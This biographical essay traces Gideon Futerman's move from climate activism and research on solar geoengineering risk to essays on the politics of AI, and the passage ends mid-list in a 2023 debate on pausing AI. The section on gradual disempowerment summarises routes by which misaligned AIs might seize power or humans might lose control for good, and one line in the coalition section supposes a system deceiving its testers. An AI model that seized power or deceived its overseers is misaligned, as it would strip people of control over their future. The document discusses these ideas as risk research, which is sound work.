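# Gideon Futerman: from geoengineering and catastrophic risk to the politics of AI

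## Education, affiliations and career to date

Gideon Futerman is a UK-based researcher who writes on catastrophic risks from climate intervention and artificial intelligence (AI). He started as a climate activist, turned to research on solar geoengineering in 2022, and has written on slowing the development of AI since 2023. His work on geoengineering informed his work on AI. When he discusses how a movement against advanced AI should present itself, his precedents include the campaigns against geoengineering experiments, nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

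A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of very large worldwide loss of life or collapse of critical systems, up to and including extinction. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, which need not involve any deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might end or cripple civilisation, includes the possibility that people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful say in where civilisation goes.

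Solar radiation modification (SRM), also called solar geoengineering, means deliberately cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight away from Earth or letting more heat escape. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Solar Radiation Modification* (2025) lists the main proposals: spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, brightening clouds over the sea, thinning high cirrus clouds, making land, sea or ice more reflective, and (largely in theory) putting mirrors in space. None of these reduces the greenhouse gas in the air.

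Much of Futerman's career is recorded only in the short biographies he has written for the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is a website for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Four versions of the biography survive, and a few institutions and publications confirm parts of them.

### Worldward and Oxford

By late 2020 Futerman was founder and president of Worldward, a youth-led climate group. Mother Jones' *Hitting Net-Zero Is Not Enough* (2020), first published by the environmental magazine Grist, gives the fullest account of the group. Worldward started quietly that spring and planned its public launch for 14 December. Futerman said it had nearly 100 volunteers, in countries including Mexico, India and Zimbabwe. In November it published a letter in the Guardian, whose co-signatories included the climate scientists James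 Hansen and Michael Mann, arguing that net-zero emissions would not be enough.

Worldward's alternative was "climate restoration". Futerman told Grist that this meant cutting emissions, removing enough carbon dioxide from the air to cancel whatever emissions remained, and then removing more to lower the concentration. The group had in mind something near pre-industrial levels, but it set no target temperature or concentration, which Futerman regarded as a decision for society. Few activist groups were willing to support carbon removal at the time. Many associated it with carbon capture at power stations, which they thought would prolong the use of fossil fuels, and in 2019 more than 600 US environmental organisations had told Congress that they would oppose any bill to promote it.

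Kim Cobb, a climate scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Grist that extreme heat and rainfall might ease if atmospheric carbon levels fell, but that the ice sheets would keep melting for centuries regardless. Futerman accepted that nobody could say how much restoration was possible, but defended it as a moral imperative. He said Worldward's job was education and open discussion, with training programmes, webinars and teaching materials to follow.

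Carbon removal and SRM are both often called geoengineering, so Futerman's later change of subject was a smaller step than it looks. Ron Baiman's notice for a talk Futerman gave to a climate group, the Healthy Planet Action Coalition, in January 2024, *Gideon Futerman on SRM and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baiman, 2024), treated the two phases as one. It credited Futerman with five years in the "geoengineering" field, first as an activist with Worldward and then as a researcher. That would put the start in early 2019, about a year before Worldward's soft launch, so the figure is either rough or includes some earlier activity. No source gives a date for Futerman's departure from Worldward.

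The independent confirmation of this period comes from Futerman's page at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge where he later worked. The page mentions youth climate advocacy and the founding of a climate restoration organisation, which it does not name. It also mentions two early projects close to the SRM research community, one on involving young people in the subject and one on what SRM experiments with low environmental impact might look like. Futerman lists himself as an author of a report on the latter.

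CSER is also the only source for what Futerman studied. According to its undated page, he was taking a year off from Earth Sciences at the University of Oxford. Baiman called him a current Oxford student in January 2024, as did the online publication AI Frontiers in the author's note to an April 2025 article. Neither named his subject, and no source records a degree.

### Cambridge: the fellowship, RESILIENCER and CSER

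According to Baiman, Futerman began researching SRM and global catastrophic risk in the summer of 2022. This is consistent with the earliest version of Futerman's forum biography, which lists him as a summer research fellow at CERI, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, and lead researcher on the RESILIENCER Project. The biography is undated, but the summer must be 2022 because he joined the forum in December 2021 and the fellowship changed its name a year later.

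Futerman's CERI fellowship and his later description of himself as a former ERA fellow most likely refer to the same summer, because the fellowship changed its name. CERI began in April 2021 as a project at the University of Cambridge. In December 2022 its summer fellowship split off under a new non-profit project, ERA (Existential Risk Alliance), and was renamed the ERA Fellowship, while CERI itself became a student group. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship*, confirms that the foundation had supported the same fellowship in March 2022 "under a different name".

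The training scheme paid its fellows to spend eight weeks in Cambridge on a research project with a mentor, but the fellowship carried no university post. It was open to beginners, and more than 60% of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates. A commenter on ERA's announcement cited 650 applications for 24 places. EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance* describes the organisation as a network of academics and students, most of them at the university.

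CSER says Futerman used the RESILIENCER project to study how SRM might both raise and lower existential risk, with particular attention to near-term actions. He describes himself as its lead researcher. Neither source gives the project's members, funding or dates.

The evidence for the CSER affiliation is stronger, though it also lacks dates. The centre's page describes planned work on scenarios of how SRM and climate change might interact with existential risk, and on what those scenarios imply for research and governance. It also describes a planned workshop, presumably the 2023 one whose report Futerman later used for his talk to Baiman's group. The page gives him no job title, but a second version of his biography calls him "Visiting Researcher at CSER" and adds an interest in AI governance. This version appears to be later than the CERI one, because his karma, the forum's running score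 of readers' votes, had risen from 695 to 1,610. Baiman's notice of January 2024 mentions Oxford but not CSER, which may mean that the visit was over by then.

CSER also recorded Futerman's interest in how the study of existential risk should be organised, which he has discussed in comments on the forum. He wondered whether Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, should give part of its assets to a wholly separate grantmaker with its own staff and culture. He complained that one scheme for letting individuals give away a funder's money seemed to include nobody from Africa or Latin America, and suggested adding a devil's advocate sceptical of longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. More recently he has said that effective altruism, particularly its AI side, has become much better at bringing in different views. He opposes electing its leaders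 because he thinks elections tend to reward popularity or consensus, which does not help if the aim is a variety of views.

### ERA's turn to AI

Futerman later worked for ERA as its research manager for climate change, according to a comment he wrote on the forum introducing himself as a former fellow and research manager. He gives no dates for the job.

Futerman wrote the comment in response to ERA's decision to concentrate on AI in 2024 and drop its other subjects, including climate. ERA had justified the decision by citing Cambridge's AI institutions and the careers of its AI alumni, and Futerman doubted both reasons. He wrote that Cambridge certainly had a strong AI community, but that it was distinguished by collaboration between people working on different risks, especially through CSER. For AI alone, he thought London might have been the better choice, since it probably had one of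 the highest concentrations of AI governance talent anywhere. He added that fellows, himself included, had told ERA they valued the mixture of subjects, and that the events well attended by every group had mostly not been about AI.

He argued that ERA had too few climate alumni for anyone to compare careers. There had been only seven, five of them from the previous summer, and by his count only three had been free to take a job for more than three months. He was also unsure whether the AI fellows did better even on ERA's preferred measure, engagement in AI safety projects. In one of the non-AI subjects, three-quarters of the 2022 fellows already had jobs or doctoral offers in work on existential risk from AI, about the same rate as that year's AI fellows.

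He then offered what he thought was a better argument for ERA's decision, that AI safety and governance have more junior jobs than most other work on existential risk, so a fellowship in AI is more likely to lead to one. But he acknowledged that the fellowship's value depends on the difference it makes, and many AI fellows might have found such jobs without it. He knew of rejected applicants who had done something like this. Fellows in other subjects tended to have less background in existential risk, so the programme may have changed their career paths more, though less predictably. On balance he thought the jobs argument favoured the switch, but he was far from sure.

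The disagreement depends on very few people, and neither side had the figures to settle it. Futerman's career is slight evidence for his side, since he came to the programme with a climate project and was working on AI within three years. ERA has kept to its decision. Its call for fellows for the early 2027 programme, which now lasts ten weeks, offers ERA places only in AI governance, technical AI governance and technical AI safety.

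### Insect welfare and AI since 2025

In a third version of the biography, in a copy from January 2025, Futerman is "(Slowly) shifting from XRisk into insect welfare" while still working on slowing AI and on SRM. "XRisk" is the forum's shorthand for existential risk. In his comments, he bases the case for insects on the ordinary argument against discriminating between species. If insects can feel pain, as he thinks the evidence suggests, he sees no principled reason to leave them out. He argues that one doesn't have to be a utilitarian to accept this, and cites the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who counts insects among the animals we owe consideration.

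He also suggested that researchers could establish what farmed insects need, so that campaigners could press for it in law and with the companies that farm them, much as the Shrimp Welfare Project has done for shrimp. They could also study what pesticides do to insects and lobby for substitutes. When the forum asked its users whether some neglected cause deserves more than a fifth of the movement's resources, he tentatively named pesticides. He has been more guarded about animal welfare as a whole. When comparing it with global health, he did not fully support it because so much depends on population ethics, the theory of how to value the creation of new lives, which he thinks is highly uncertain.

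There is no record of a post or publication in insect welfare, and all the dated evidence since then concerns AI. In April 2025 AI Frontiers published an article on the race to superintelligence by Futerman and Corin Katzke, and described Futerman as an independent researcher on global catastrophic risks from AI and SRM. That summer he joined MATS, a programme that trains researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its scholars work with a mentor for two months, and the 2025 research phase was scheduled for 16 June to 22 August.

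His topic there was gradual disempowerment. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states gradually, rather than through a sudden AI takeover. These systems serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human work and thought. As AI takes over that work, both sources of influence weaken, and small improvements in AI may be enough to cause this.

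On 29 July Futerman (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, summarised an early draft of a paper on the subject and thanked four mentors, David Duvenaud, Raymond Douglas, David Krueger and Jan Kulveit. The draft asks how people could lose control for good even if they were still able to switch the machines off. It sets out eight routes:

- Some start with the people in charge of the AI systems, who might concentrate power in their own hands or give it to the AIs willingly.
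- Others start with the AIs and their effects: misaligned systems might seize power, the law might lock their position in, or a culture shaped by AI might change what people value.
- The rest come from the way societies work. A shutdown might cost too much, a human veto might be a competitive handicap, or people might never coordinate well enough to act.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls a loss of human influence existential only if it is so extensive and permanent that it curtails humanity's future, so heavy automation alone is not enough. Futerman's definition meets this condition because it requires that humanity can no longer exert any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. The hard part is showing that a given route leads to a loss that extensive and that it cannot be reversed. For instance, if shutdown would be very disruptive, people have a reason to delay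 it, but the disempowerment is permanent only if shutdown never becomes less disruptive and nobody is ever willing to accept the disruption.

The latest version of Futerman's biography, in a copy from December 2025, reads "Currently working on gradual disempowerment at MATS". The summer phase had been scheduled to end more than three months earlier. No institution's page shows whether he was still there, and no later affiliation is on record. In a comment from the same copy, he writes that effective altruism has helped him do a lot of good, but that he was thinking about existential risk before he came across it and there is "a pretty decent chance" he would have ended up in AI safety anyway.

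## Research on solar geoengineering and catastrophic risk

Most of Futerman's research concerns one form of SRM, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). Aircraft flying high above the weather would release sulphur dioxide, or another substance that forms fine particles, and the particles would spread into a thin reflective haze. Large volcanic eruptions produce such a haze, and the world cooled for a year or two after Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991.

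SAI would offset warming imperfectly, because greenhouse gases would keep trapping heat. It could return the average temperature to an earlier level and still leave rainfall different from before, and it would have no effect during the polar night, when there is no sunlight to reflect. The particles would also need constant replacement, because most fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

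Futerman asks whether SRM would make a global catastrophe more or less likely. By limiting warming, it might prevent some of the failed harvests, water shortages and political strain that could lead to one. But states might fight over who controls it or run it badly, and if it stopped suddenly, the warming it had prevented would follow quickly.

In 2022 he accused 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers advice organisation, of looking at only half of this question. Its guide to climate change had warned that solar geoengineering might pose greater risks than climate change, so work to advance it could be harmful. Futerman replied in *What 80000 Hours gets wrong about solar geoengineering* that nobody had properly compared the two sets of risks. The only source the guide cited there was a paper by the researcher John Halstead, who thought the danger from a sudden stop was small. Futerman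 wanted people to work out which kinds of research would reduce the risk. He thought some kinds might do harm, and he was not arguing for deployment.

Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the guide, answered that he had meant only work that advances the technology. He added that his reviewers did not think SRM research was among the very best things a reader could do about climate change. That claim is more modest and harder to rebut, and Futerman's best argument against it was how few people were doing the work. He estimated that the core community of SRM researchers had about 100 people and that about five people studied how SRM bears on catastrophic risk, so one more person might make a real difference.

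### Termination shock and latent risk

Termination shock is the large, rapid warming that would follow if SRM stopped while greenhouse gas levels were still high. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming*, treated it as a latent risk, one that lies dormant under one set of conditions and becomes active under another. A world that used SAI to hide several degrees of warming might run smoothly for decades, until a nuclear war or a severe solar storm stopped the flights. The survivors would then face extreme warming on top of the first disaster. Termination shock worried Tang and Kemp more than any other way SAI might contribute to catastrophe. They thought a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk, but they doubted that states could keep up such coordination for decades.

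Stopping stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would not necessarily be disastrous, because someone could resume the injections in the several months between the last flight and the onset of warming. In his criticism of 80,000 Hours, Futerman concluded that a termination shock would probably require an earlier catastrophe. SAI is cheap enough for many states to carry out, so a government that wanted to stop it permanently would have to restrain every other state capable of restarting it, which he thought mostly implausible.

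He also doubted that termination would make a nuclear war worse. By his figures, the sulphate in the stratosphere would fall to about 37% of its original amount in a year, while soot from burning cities would take 4.6 years to fall as far. Losing the sulphate while the soot still blocked the sun might slightly reduce the cooling. Futerman called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and did not expect it to hold for a volcanic eruption or an asteroid strike.

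### The Cambridge workshop

Futerman held a first workshop on SRM and catastrophic risk in Utrecht in September 2022, with scholars from 13 European institutions, as he told a geoengineering mailing list in *RESILIENCER Workshop on SRM and Global Catastrophic Risk Report* (2023). He and CSER researcher SJ Beard hosted a larger one for the centre at Homerton College, Cambridge, on 28 and 29 March 2023. CSER published their report that November.

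Futerman and Beard's *Report of a workshop on Managing the contribution of Solar Radiation Modification* lists 29 attendees, including the hosts and three notetakers. Among them were Aaron Tang, co-author of the work on latent risk, the writers Mark Lynas and Oliver Morton, and Anders Sandberg, who studies existential risk. Futerman wrote the report from the notes. He marked each claim with a letter for the discussion group it came from, so readers can see which ideas came up more than once.

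The group worked from stories that 15 experts, seven of whom also came to Cambridge, had written online between November 2022 and January 2023. The experts used ParEvo, a web tool for writing alternative futures collectively. Everyone starts from the same opening, and in each round every participant anonymously adds a paragraph to a storyline of their choice. A storyline branches when several people extend it and ends when nobody does. Rick Davies, who devised the tool, describes the result as a tree of stories (*ParEvo*, 2020). He wanted many futures because planning for only one or two leaves people unprepared for most of what could happen, an argument he takes from cybernetics in *Evaluating the Future* (2020).

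The stories covered the years 2030 to 2050, and the organisers encouraged participants to write about futures with a heightened risk of catastrophe. One scenario that the workshop groups then discussed ends in termination shock:

1. A large SRM scheme is running and most of the world tolerates it. One major power has no objection, or even supports it.
2. Extreme weather strikes, and people in that country blame SRM. Scientists may be unable to say whether they are right, and the public may not believe them anyway.
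3. Domestic pressure turns the government against the scheme. Populists or religious movements might add to it.
4. The government threatens conflict unless the deployment stops.
5. Other states believe the threat. They judge, rightly or wrongly, that stopping is less dangerous than fighting.
6. The deployment ends and the hidden warming arrives.

Futerman had thought this kind of deliberate stop mostly implausible a few months earlier. The scenario partly addresses his objection, since a powerful enough state might deter everyone else from flying the aircraft, though it would have to keep deterring them. Some participants doubted that a change of policy after an election, in the United States for example, would last long enough to produce the worst effects.

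The scenario also ends before reaching a catastrophe, and nobody at the workshop discussed exactly how termination shock would cause one. Futerman and Beard attributed this partly to a lack of research, and asked for studies of the worst cases and of how societies might adapt.

An exercise like this can show that a chain of events is coherent and where someone might interrupt it, for instance by building public trust in the scientists who study extreme weather, but it does not produce probabilities. The organisers had asked for dangerous futures, so the number of wars in the stories is not evidence of how often SRM would lead to war. Adding detail also makes a story less likely. Futerman has said that a good scenario should have a probability of zero, like a single point on a probability distribution. ParEvo asks participants to pick the most and least likely storylines, as *Four types of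 futures that should be covered* (2022) explains, but this only ranks the stories against one another. Futerman and Beard accept that what a group finds plausible may reflect the group as much as the world.

Every path to catastrophe that the participants found plausible involved severe climate impacts, termination shock or conflict between states. Some thought a dispute over SRM could escalate to nuclear war, perhaps after an attack on the equipment, while others thought this unlikely or expected any escalation to be slow enough for diplomacy to work. Several pointed out that SRM might prevent wars by easing the strains of a hotter climate. The participants largely dismissed the idea of a lone billionaire cooling the planet.

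They were more concerned about what they called "wild" deployment, which climate models seldom cover. Two rival coalitions might each run their own scheme, one brightening clouds and the other injecting aerosols, and cool the planet too much as they competed for control. AI might help calibrate a deployment and make it look less political, but it might also choose a cooling pattern that nobody could explain. The finer control it offered could also make other countries suspect that the deployment was a weapon.

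In many of these discussions, leaders' beliefs about SRM mattered more than its effects on the climate. A government that thinks control of the "global thermostat" is vital to its power may risk a war for it, even if the real stakes are modest. Several participants therefore feared securitisation, in which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. They expected it to bring secrecy and suspicion, and to exclude civil society from decisions.

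Futerman and Beard make several recommendations, which the participants did not necessarily endorse. They want governance with broad international support and joint research between rivals such as the United States and China. They ask armed forces to stay out of SRM research, though a state that already sees a strategic advantage in SRM has little reason to keep its military out. They also advise everyone in the field not to exaggerate how powerful or controllable the technology is, but acknowledge that playing down SRM, while it may calm rivalry between states, also hides questions of power from the public and weakens democratic control.

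In a forum post, *Managing the contribution of Solar Radiation Modification*, Futerman explained that the recommendations were for people already working on SRM, because he had spent the previous year trying to get that community to take catastrophic risk into account. He did not present them as the best use of additional donations. The participants thought SRM researchers had little influence and would have less as the technology became better known.

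### SRM and climate tipping points

The possible benefits got less attention in Cambridge, although some participants thought that reducing climate damage might be SRM's largest effect on catastrophic risk. Futerman, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) examined one part of that benefit in *The interaction of solar radiation modification with Earth system tipping elements*, a review in *Earth System Dynamics*. A tipping element is a part of the Earth system, such as an ice sheet, in which a small extra push past some threshold sets off a self-sustaining change. The review largely follows the catalogue of tipping elements by David Armstrong McKay, who was one of the referees for the 2023 preprint of the same title.

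The seven authors covered 15 systems. For each, they identified the drivers that push it towards its threshold, such as warmer air or reduced rainfall, and then asked how far SRM would counteract them. They used direct modelling where it existed, but often had to infer the effect from the drivers alone. They assumed a favourable case called peak-shaving, in which SAI cools the planet fairly evenly and holds warming to a fixed limit, such as 1.5°C, until carbon removal brings greenhouse gases down. They always compared SRM with a scenario that had the same emissions but no SRM.

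Greenland is one of the more promising cases because its ice melts mainly from the top, in warm air that SRM would cool quickly. Melting lowers the surface into warmer air and darkens it so that it absorbs more sunlight, and both effects cause further melting. The review cites a study by Moore and colleagues in which injecting five million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year for 50 years cut ice losses by an average of 35%, though the result depended heavily on the model. Other studies disagree about whether SRM could prevent a collapse or only slow it.

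In West Antarctica, warm seawater melts the undersides of the floating ice shelves that hold back the glaciers behind them. Much of the ice rests on bedrock that lies below sea level and slopes downwards inland, so as the ice retreats it meets deeper water and loses mass faster. The ocean takes decades to centuries to respond to cooler air. In one set of simulations by Sutter and colleagues, SRM could delay or prevent collapse under moderate emissions only if it began by mid-century, and it could not prevent collapse under very high emissions. SRM might even make the ice loss worse, since cooler air carries less snow to the ice sheet.

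Average temperature is a poor guide to whether solar radiation modification (SRM) would prevent tipping. In the Amazon, for example, SRM could restore the temperature without restoring the rainfall, and it would not reduce deforestation. Futerman and colleagues warn that the risk of tipping could rise in parts of the forest even if it fell overall.

They judged that SRM would probably reduce the drivers of tipping at least partly for nine of the 15 systems. For four, they could not say whether it would help or harm, and they found none for which the overall effect was purely harmful. They rated their uncertainty as considerable to very large for 13 systems and did not find strong evidence for any. They call the percentages behind these judgements best guesses. They were more doubtful about using SRM to reverse tipping once it has begun, partly because nobody can predict exactly when it will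 begin. The review therefore gives little support to keeping SRM in reserve for an emergency.

Direct modelling is starting to fill the gaps. *Response of Tipping Elements to Different Strategies of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used an Earth system model to compare different temperature targets and injection latitudes. But better climate models cannot test the assumption that someone will run the programme well for decades. A Mexican project tried to account for failure, and its results are summarised in the Degrees Initiative's *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*. SRM brought a net economic benefit only with strong emissions cuts, a tiny chance of failure and a slow, orderly end. An abrupt stop greatly increased the losses. The tipping-point review assumes stable cooperation, which many participants in the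 Cambridge workshop did not expect.

### The dispute over simple and complex risk

In "Beyond Simple Existential Risk", a talk at an effective altruism conference in Rotterdam in November 2022, Futerman had explained why he combined such different methods. He said that effective altruists usually list separate hazards, such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, estimate how likely each is to destroy humanity, and work on the worst. In this "simple" approach, they look for a clear mechanism by which each hazard could kill everyone. Climate change ranks low by that standard, and the philosopher Toby Ord had put its existential risk at about one in 1,000.

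Futerman thought this left out too much. He gave the example of a peanut allergy, in which the peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room is the exposure. A society can likewise be vulnerable to a fairly small shock. A pandemic could make countries cut off transport just as climate change has damaged their harvests, and the two together could cause a famine that neither would have caused alone. Asking which of them was the real risk makes little sense. SRM is an especially awkward case because it reduces one hazard while creating a new vulnerability. He wanted researchers to combine models, expert judgement, history and scenarios, and funders to pay for some work that they personally expected to fail. He compared the simple approach to Newtonian physics and did not think it was wrong.

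Ord replied in the comments that he also wanted both, but would start with a simple model because other people can check its conclusions, and would add complexity only to fix an obvious fault. Another commenter asked Futerman to make his approach testable, for example with network models. The later workshop report did not meet that request. Its diagram links 14 themes with arrows, but Futerman and Beard say the arrows do not show how strong the links are.

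The longest exchange was with Halstead, whose *Climate Change & Longtermism* Futerman had used in the talk as an example of the simple approach. Halstead wrote that he still did not understand where they disagreed. Futerman answered that he had less faith in the existing research, especially as grounds for ruling out a danger. He thinks the claim that something will not contribute to existential risk needs more evidence than the claim that it plausibly could.

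Halstead objected that estimates from economic models that add up the damage from climate change typically leave the world 1–5% poorer than it would otherwise be, which is far from collapse, and that deaths from weather disasters have fallen greatly over the past century. He also argued that Futerman's reasoning would apply to too many other problems. If climate change could bring down civilisation through a cascade of smaller failures, so could badly priced water or the war on drugs, and it would be hard to explain how such a fragile world had survived this long.

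Futerman said that the economic models work best near present conditions and may miss the extreme cases that matter here. On the economy's fragility, he said that it has been highly globalised for only a few decades, so a cascade with a 5% chance of happening in a century would probably not have happened yet. He agreed that other problems could contribute to such cascades. When Halstead asked for a number, Futerman said climate change might add anything from less than 0.01 to 2 percentage points to existential risk, though he had little confidence in such figures.

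The bottom of that range is close to Halstead's own view. Futerman agreed that climate change was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but disputed Halstead's confidence that the chance was tiny. Halstead thought they read the evidence on climate impacts differently, rather than holding it to different standards. He said that after six years of studying the subject, he still struggled to see the danger.

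Futerman is right that the lack of a known mechanism for catastrophe is weak evidence of safety when few people have looked for one. But Halstead had looked, and he asked for an example of a cascade that would end in catastrophe. Futerman cited published work on cascades and listed pressures such as food shortages, displacement and weaker governments, but he did not explain how they would combine to bring down civilisation. His work on SRM has the same gap, since the Cambridge scenario stops at the warming and does not describe what would follow.

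## Essays on AI coalitions and a pause

Futerman began writing about the politics of AI in early 2023, when AI's critics were divided among themselves. The AI safety community worries most about catastrophic risks from advanced systems, including human extinction. The AI ethics community works on present harms, such as biased decisions about jobs or policing, and on the power of the companies behind the technology. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Many ethics researchers attacked it for focusing on speculative dangers when the industry was already harming people.

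Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, collected each side's complaints about the other. Ethics researchers accused the safety community of putting probabilities on catastrophes without evidence, recruiting from a narrow elite, and drawing money and official attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Safety researchers complained that their critics often offered insults instead of arguments. They also feared that working only on present harms might be futile if AI went on to cause a catastrophe.

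Bristow and colleagues regard the two camps as caricatures. Many people fit neither, and members of both distrust the technology companies and support many of the same policies. But Bristow and colleagues find one real disagreement that underlies many of the others. Safety researchers generally expect that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. People who disagree about that will also disagree about how drastic regulation should be.

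### A shared battle

Futerman published *We are fighting a shared battle* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 March 2023, shortly before the open letter appeared. He warned readers that he was not an expert on AI governance and that little in the essay was original. Several researchers had already tried to reconcile the two communities, mostly by proposing narrower cooperation, often on research, whereas Futerman wanted a political alliance.

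He started from the claim that AI development is a choice. He argued that AI systems cause harm only because developers give them the capabilities and power to do it, and that the harm would stop if companies stopped developing them and people stopped deploying them. He also argued that societies do not have to accept whatever companies decide, citing the curbing of colonial-era trading companies, American trust-busting in the Progressive Era and the treatment of German industry after the Second World War.

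He argued that only a few people were making the choice, mainly those at OpenAI and DeepMind. He traced AI's harms to the power of such companies to make decisions, without any oversight, that affect much of humanity. He thought their conduct gave no reason to trust them. Google had fired prominent members of its ethics team for speaking out about language models, and Microsoft had fired an entire ethics team.

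If that diagnosis is right, the two communities can disagree about what AI is and still want the same things. Futerman compared two worlds. In one, language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase critics use for systems that string together plausible text without understanding it. The pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, is then an excuse for releasing crude and harmful products. In the other, superintelligence is close and the same research might end in catastrophe. He thought that in either world both communities should want to slow or halt the research, reduce the hype, and have the public and governments examine whether anyone should build advanced AI at all.

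He included research because he did not think rules on deployment would be enough. In the first world, research brings companies money and influence that make careless deployment more likely, a worry also raised in the debate over SRM. In the second, simply having a dangerous system may be an unacceptable risk, because governance can break down and the system might deceive the people testing it.

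Futerman also thought each community had strengths the other lacked. Ethics researchers had been better at countering hype, whereas safety researchers might even have sped up AI development. But safety techniques had made chatbots better behaved, and the prospect of extinction gave the public a reason to treat the matter as urgent. He wanted the alliance to form quickly, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 had politicians' attention and before a growing movement of technology enthusiasts could outmanoeuvre both groups.

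The coalition Futerman had in mind would work through newspaper articles, protests, political parties and the courts. Its legal options included competition law, copyright suits and liability for what generative AI produces. He thought the courts were underused, and suggested that AI companies' own statements about the risks might support more speculative suits, as had happened over climate change. The coalition could also press for compute governance, or control of the chips and computing power needed to train AI.

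The weak point in the diagnosis is that it assumes a single cause. A public agency can wrongly refuse people benefits using a crude scoring system that has no connection to OpenAI or DeepMind, and halting frontier research would leave that system running. Futerman answered that governments and armies usually adopt such systems because of hype from the same few companies. That may explain some purchases made since ChatGPT's release, but biased software existed before the hype.

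### Three objections

David Mathers replied to the essay within half an hour. He argued that if AI is a stochastic parrot, the expected harm is much smaller, and the benefits of commercial development are much more likely to outweigh it. He gave the example of wind farms, which harm wildlife but are not bad overall. Futerman answered that even a crude system could cause an existential catastrophe if someone connected it to nuclear command and control. He added that ethics researchers were in practice more hostile to AI development than safety researchers, the opposite of what one would expect from Mathers's reasoning.

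Mathers was not persuaded, arguing that the nuclear danger called for a much more targeted remedy than blocking AI, and that people's hostility to a technology often has little to do with how much harm they expect from it. Futerman then said he was writing for people who already thought the current path was too risky, whatever their reason. He thought the distinction hardly mattered for them.

That makes the argument more defensible but much narrower. The size of the expected harm also matters again once the coalition has to choose a policy. A cap on training compute might do a lot to reduce the risk from superintelligence but almost nothing about a biased hiring tool that runs on an ordinary server. Compulsory audits of hiring tools would do the reverse. The two communities could agree to back each other's measures, but that would be a bargain between people with different aims.

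In November 2023, a commenter called titotal proposed such a bargain in a forum discussion on *JWS's Quick takes* (2023), a user's collection of short posts. Titotal wanted "actual solidarity and bridge building" over present harms, and complained that the safety community had hardly supported the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru when Google pushed her out. Mathers asked what this would look like. He thought kind words would not change much, and that if titotal wanted effective altruists to spend money and labour on it, someone first had to show that this would do more good than their other causes. Titotal replied with the example of a council on which 30% of members care about present harms and 30% about existential risk. Neither group can pass anything alone, but together they have a majority for a combined bill.

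Another user, harfe, said this still did not explain what anyone should do. When someone linked Futerman's essay as a possible answer, harfe found it unsatisfying too, arguing that few people who worried about existential risk would accept that it hardly mattered how close superintelligence was, and that campaigners were already pursuing protests and compute governance. Futerman himself had called the form of the coalition an open question. His most concrete advice on bridge-building was to stop mocking and insulting one another and refusing to talk. That costs nothing, but lawsuits and campaigns need money, and he did not say where it would come from.

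Keller Scholl made a different objection to the essay. Governments were able to block the technologies in Futerman's examples by regulation, sometimes under public pressure, because they did not regard progress in those fields as a core national interest. The United States and China do regard AI that way. Scholl thought AI could be slowed, but that persuading two rival superpowers to give up a militarily useful technology while tensions were rising would be unprecedented.

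Futerman conceded that this might be "straightforwardly correct", though he mentioned bioweapons as a possible precedent. He also argued that neither government was likely to welcome private rivals to its own power, and private companies were building foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. He added that these models might be no more useful to armies than specialised systems. That claim was always doubtful, because a general model that can write software and analyse intelligence has obvious military uses. Concern about rival power gives a government a reason to control the companies, but it could do that by taking over their work instead of stopping it.

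### What the precedents support

In the shared-battle essay, Futerman wrote that coalitions much smaller and poorer than those AI's critics could assemble had halted the development of SRM for at least a decade. Others had restricted nuclear energy and, in several regions, genetically modified (GM) crops. He used these cases again to answer Clare's (2023) *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*. Clare's model was the local campaigner against new housing, who never says they oppose housing and asks only that it be affordable, attractive and wildlife-friendly.

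Futerman replied that successful movements had opposed their technologies openly. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, had called on Harvard to shut down SCoPEx, a planned SRM experiment in the stratosphere. Anti-nuclear campaigners had been just as direct. He agreed that "pause" might not be the best rallying word, and preferred a message about injustice or about the danger of the technology and of letting companies build it.

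The precedents support his view that organised opposition can stop research that capable scientists want to do, even at an early stage, and can do so without disguising its aim. But SRM was an easy target, with few researchers and no product to sell. By March 2023 AI companies had large investors and a great many users, and both stood to lose from a halt.

A country that bans GM crops keeps them out of its own fields even if its neighbours grow them, so a partial victory is still worth having. But if the danger is that someone somewhere builds an uncontrollable superintelligence, a ban in half the world may only change who builds it. The precedents therefore apply better to AI's present harms than to the extinction risk that gives the coalition its urgency. A campaign's success also doesn't show that it deserved to succeed, and Mathers's question about costs and benefits applies to nuclear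 power as much as to AI.

### The 2023 debate on a pause

The forum held a written debate on pausing AI in September 2023. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, distinguished the ideal pause, which would bind every country, from the kind that governments would probably adopt, and expected the realistic kind to do harm in three ways:

- Safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on real systems and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4.
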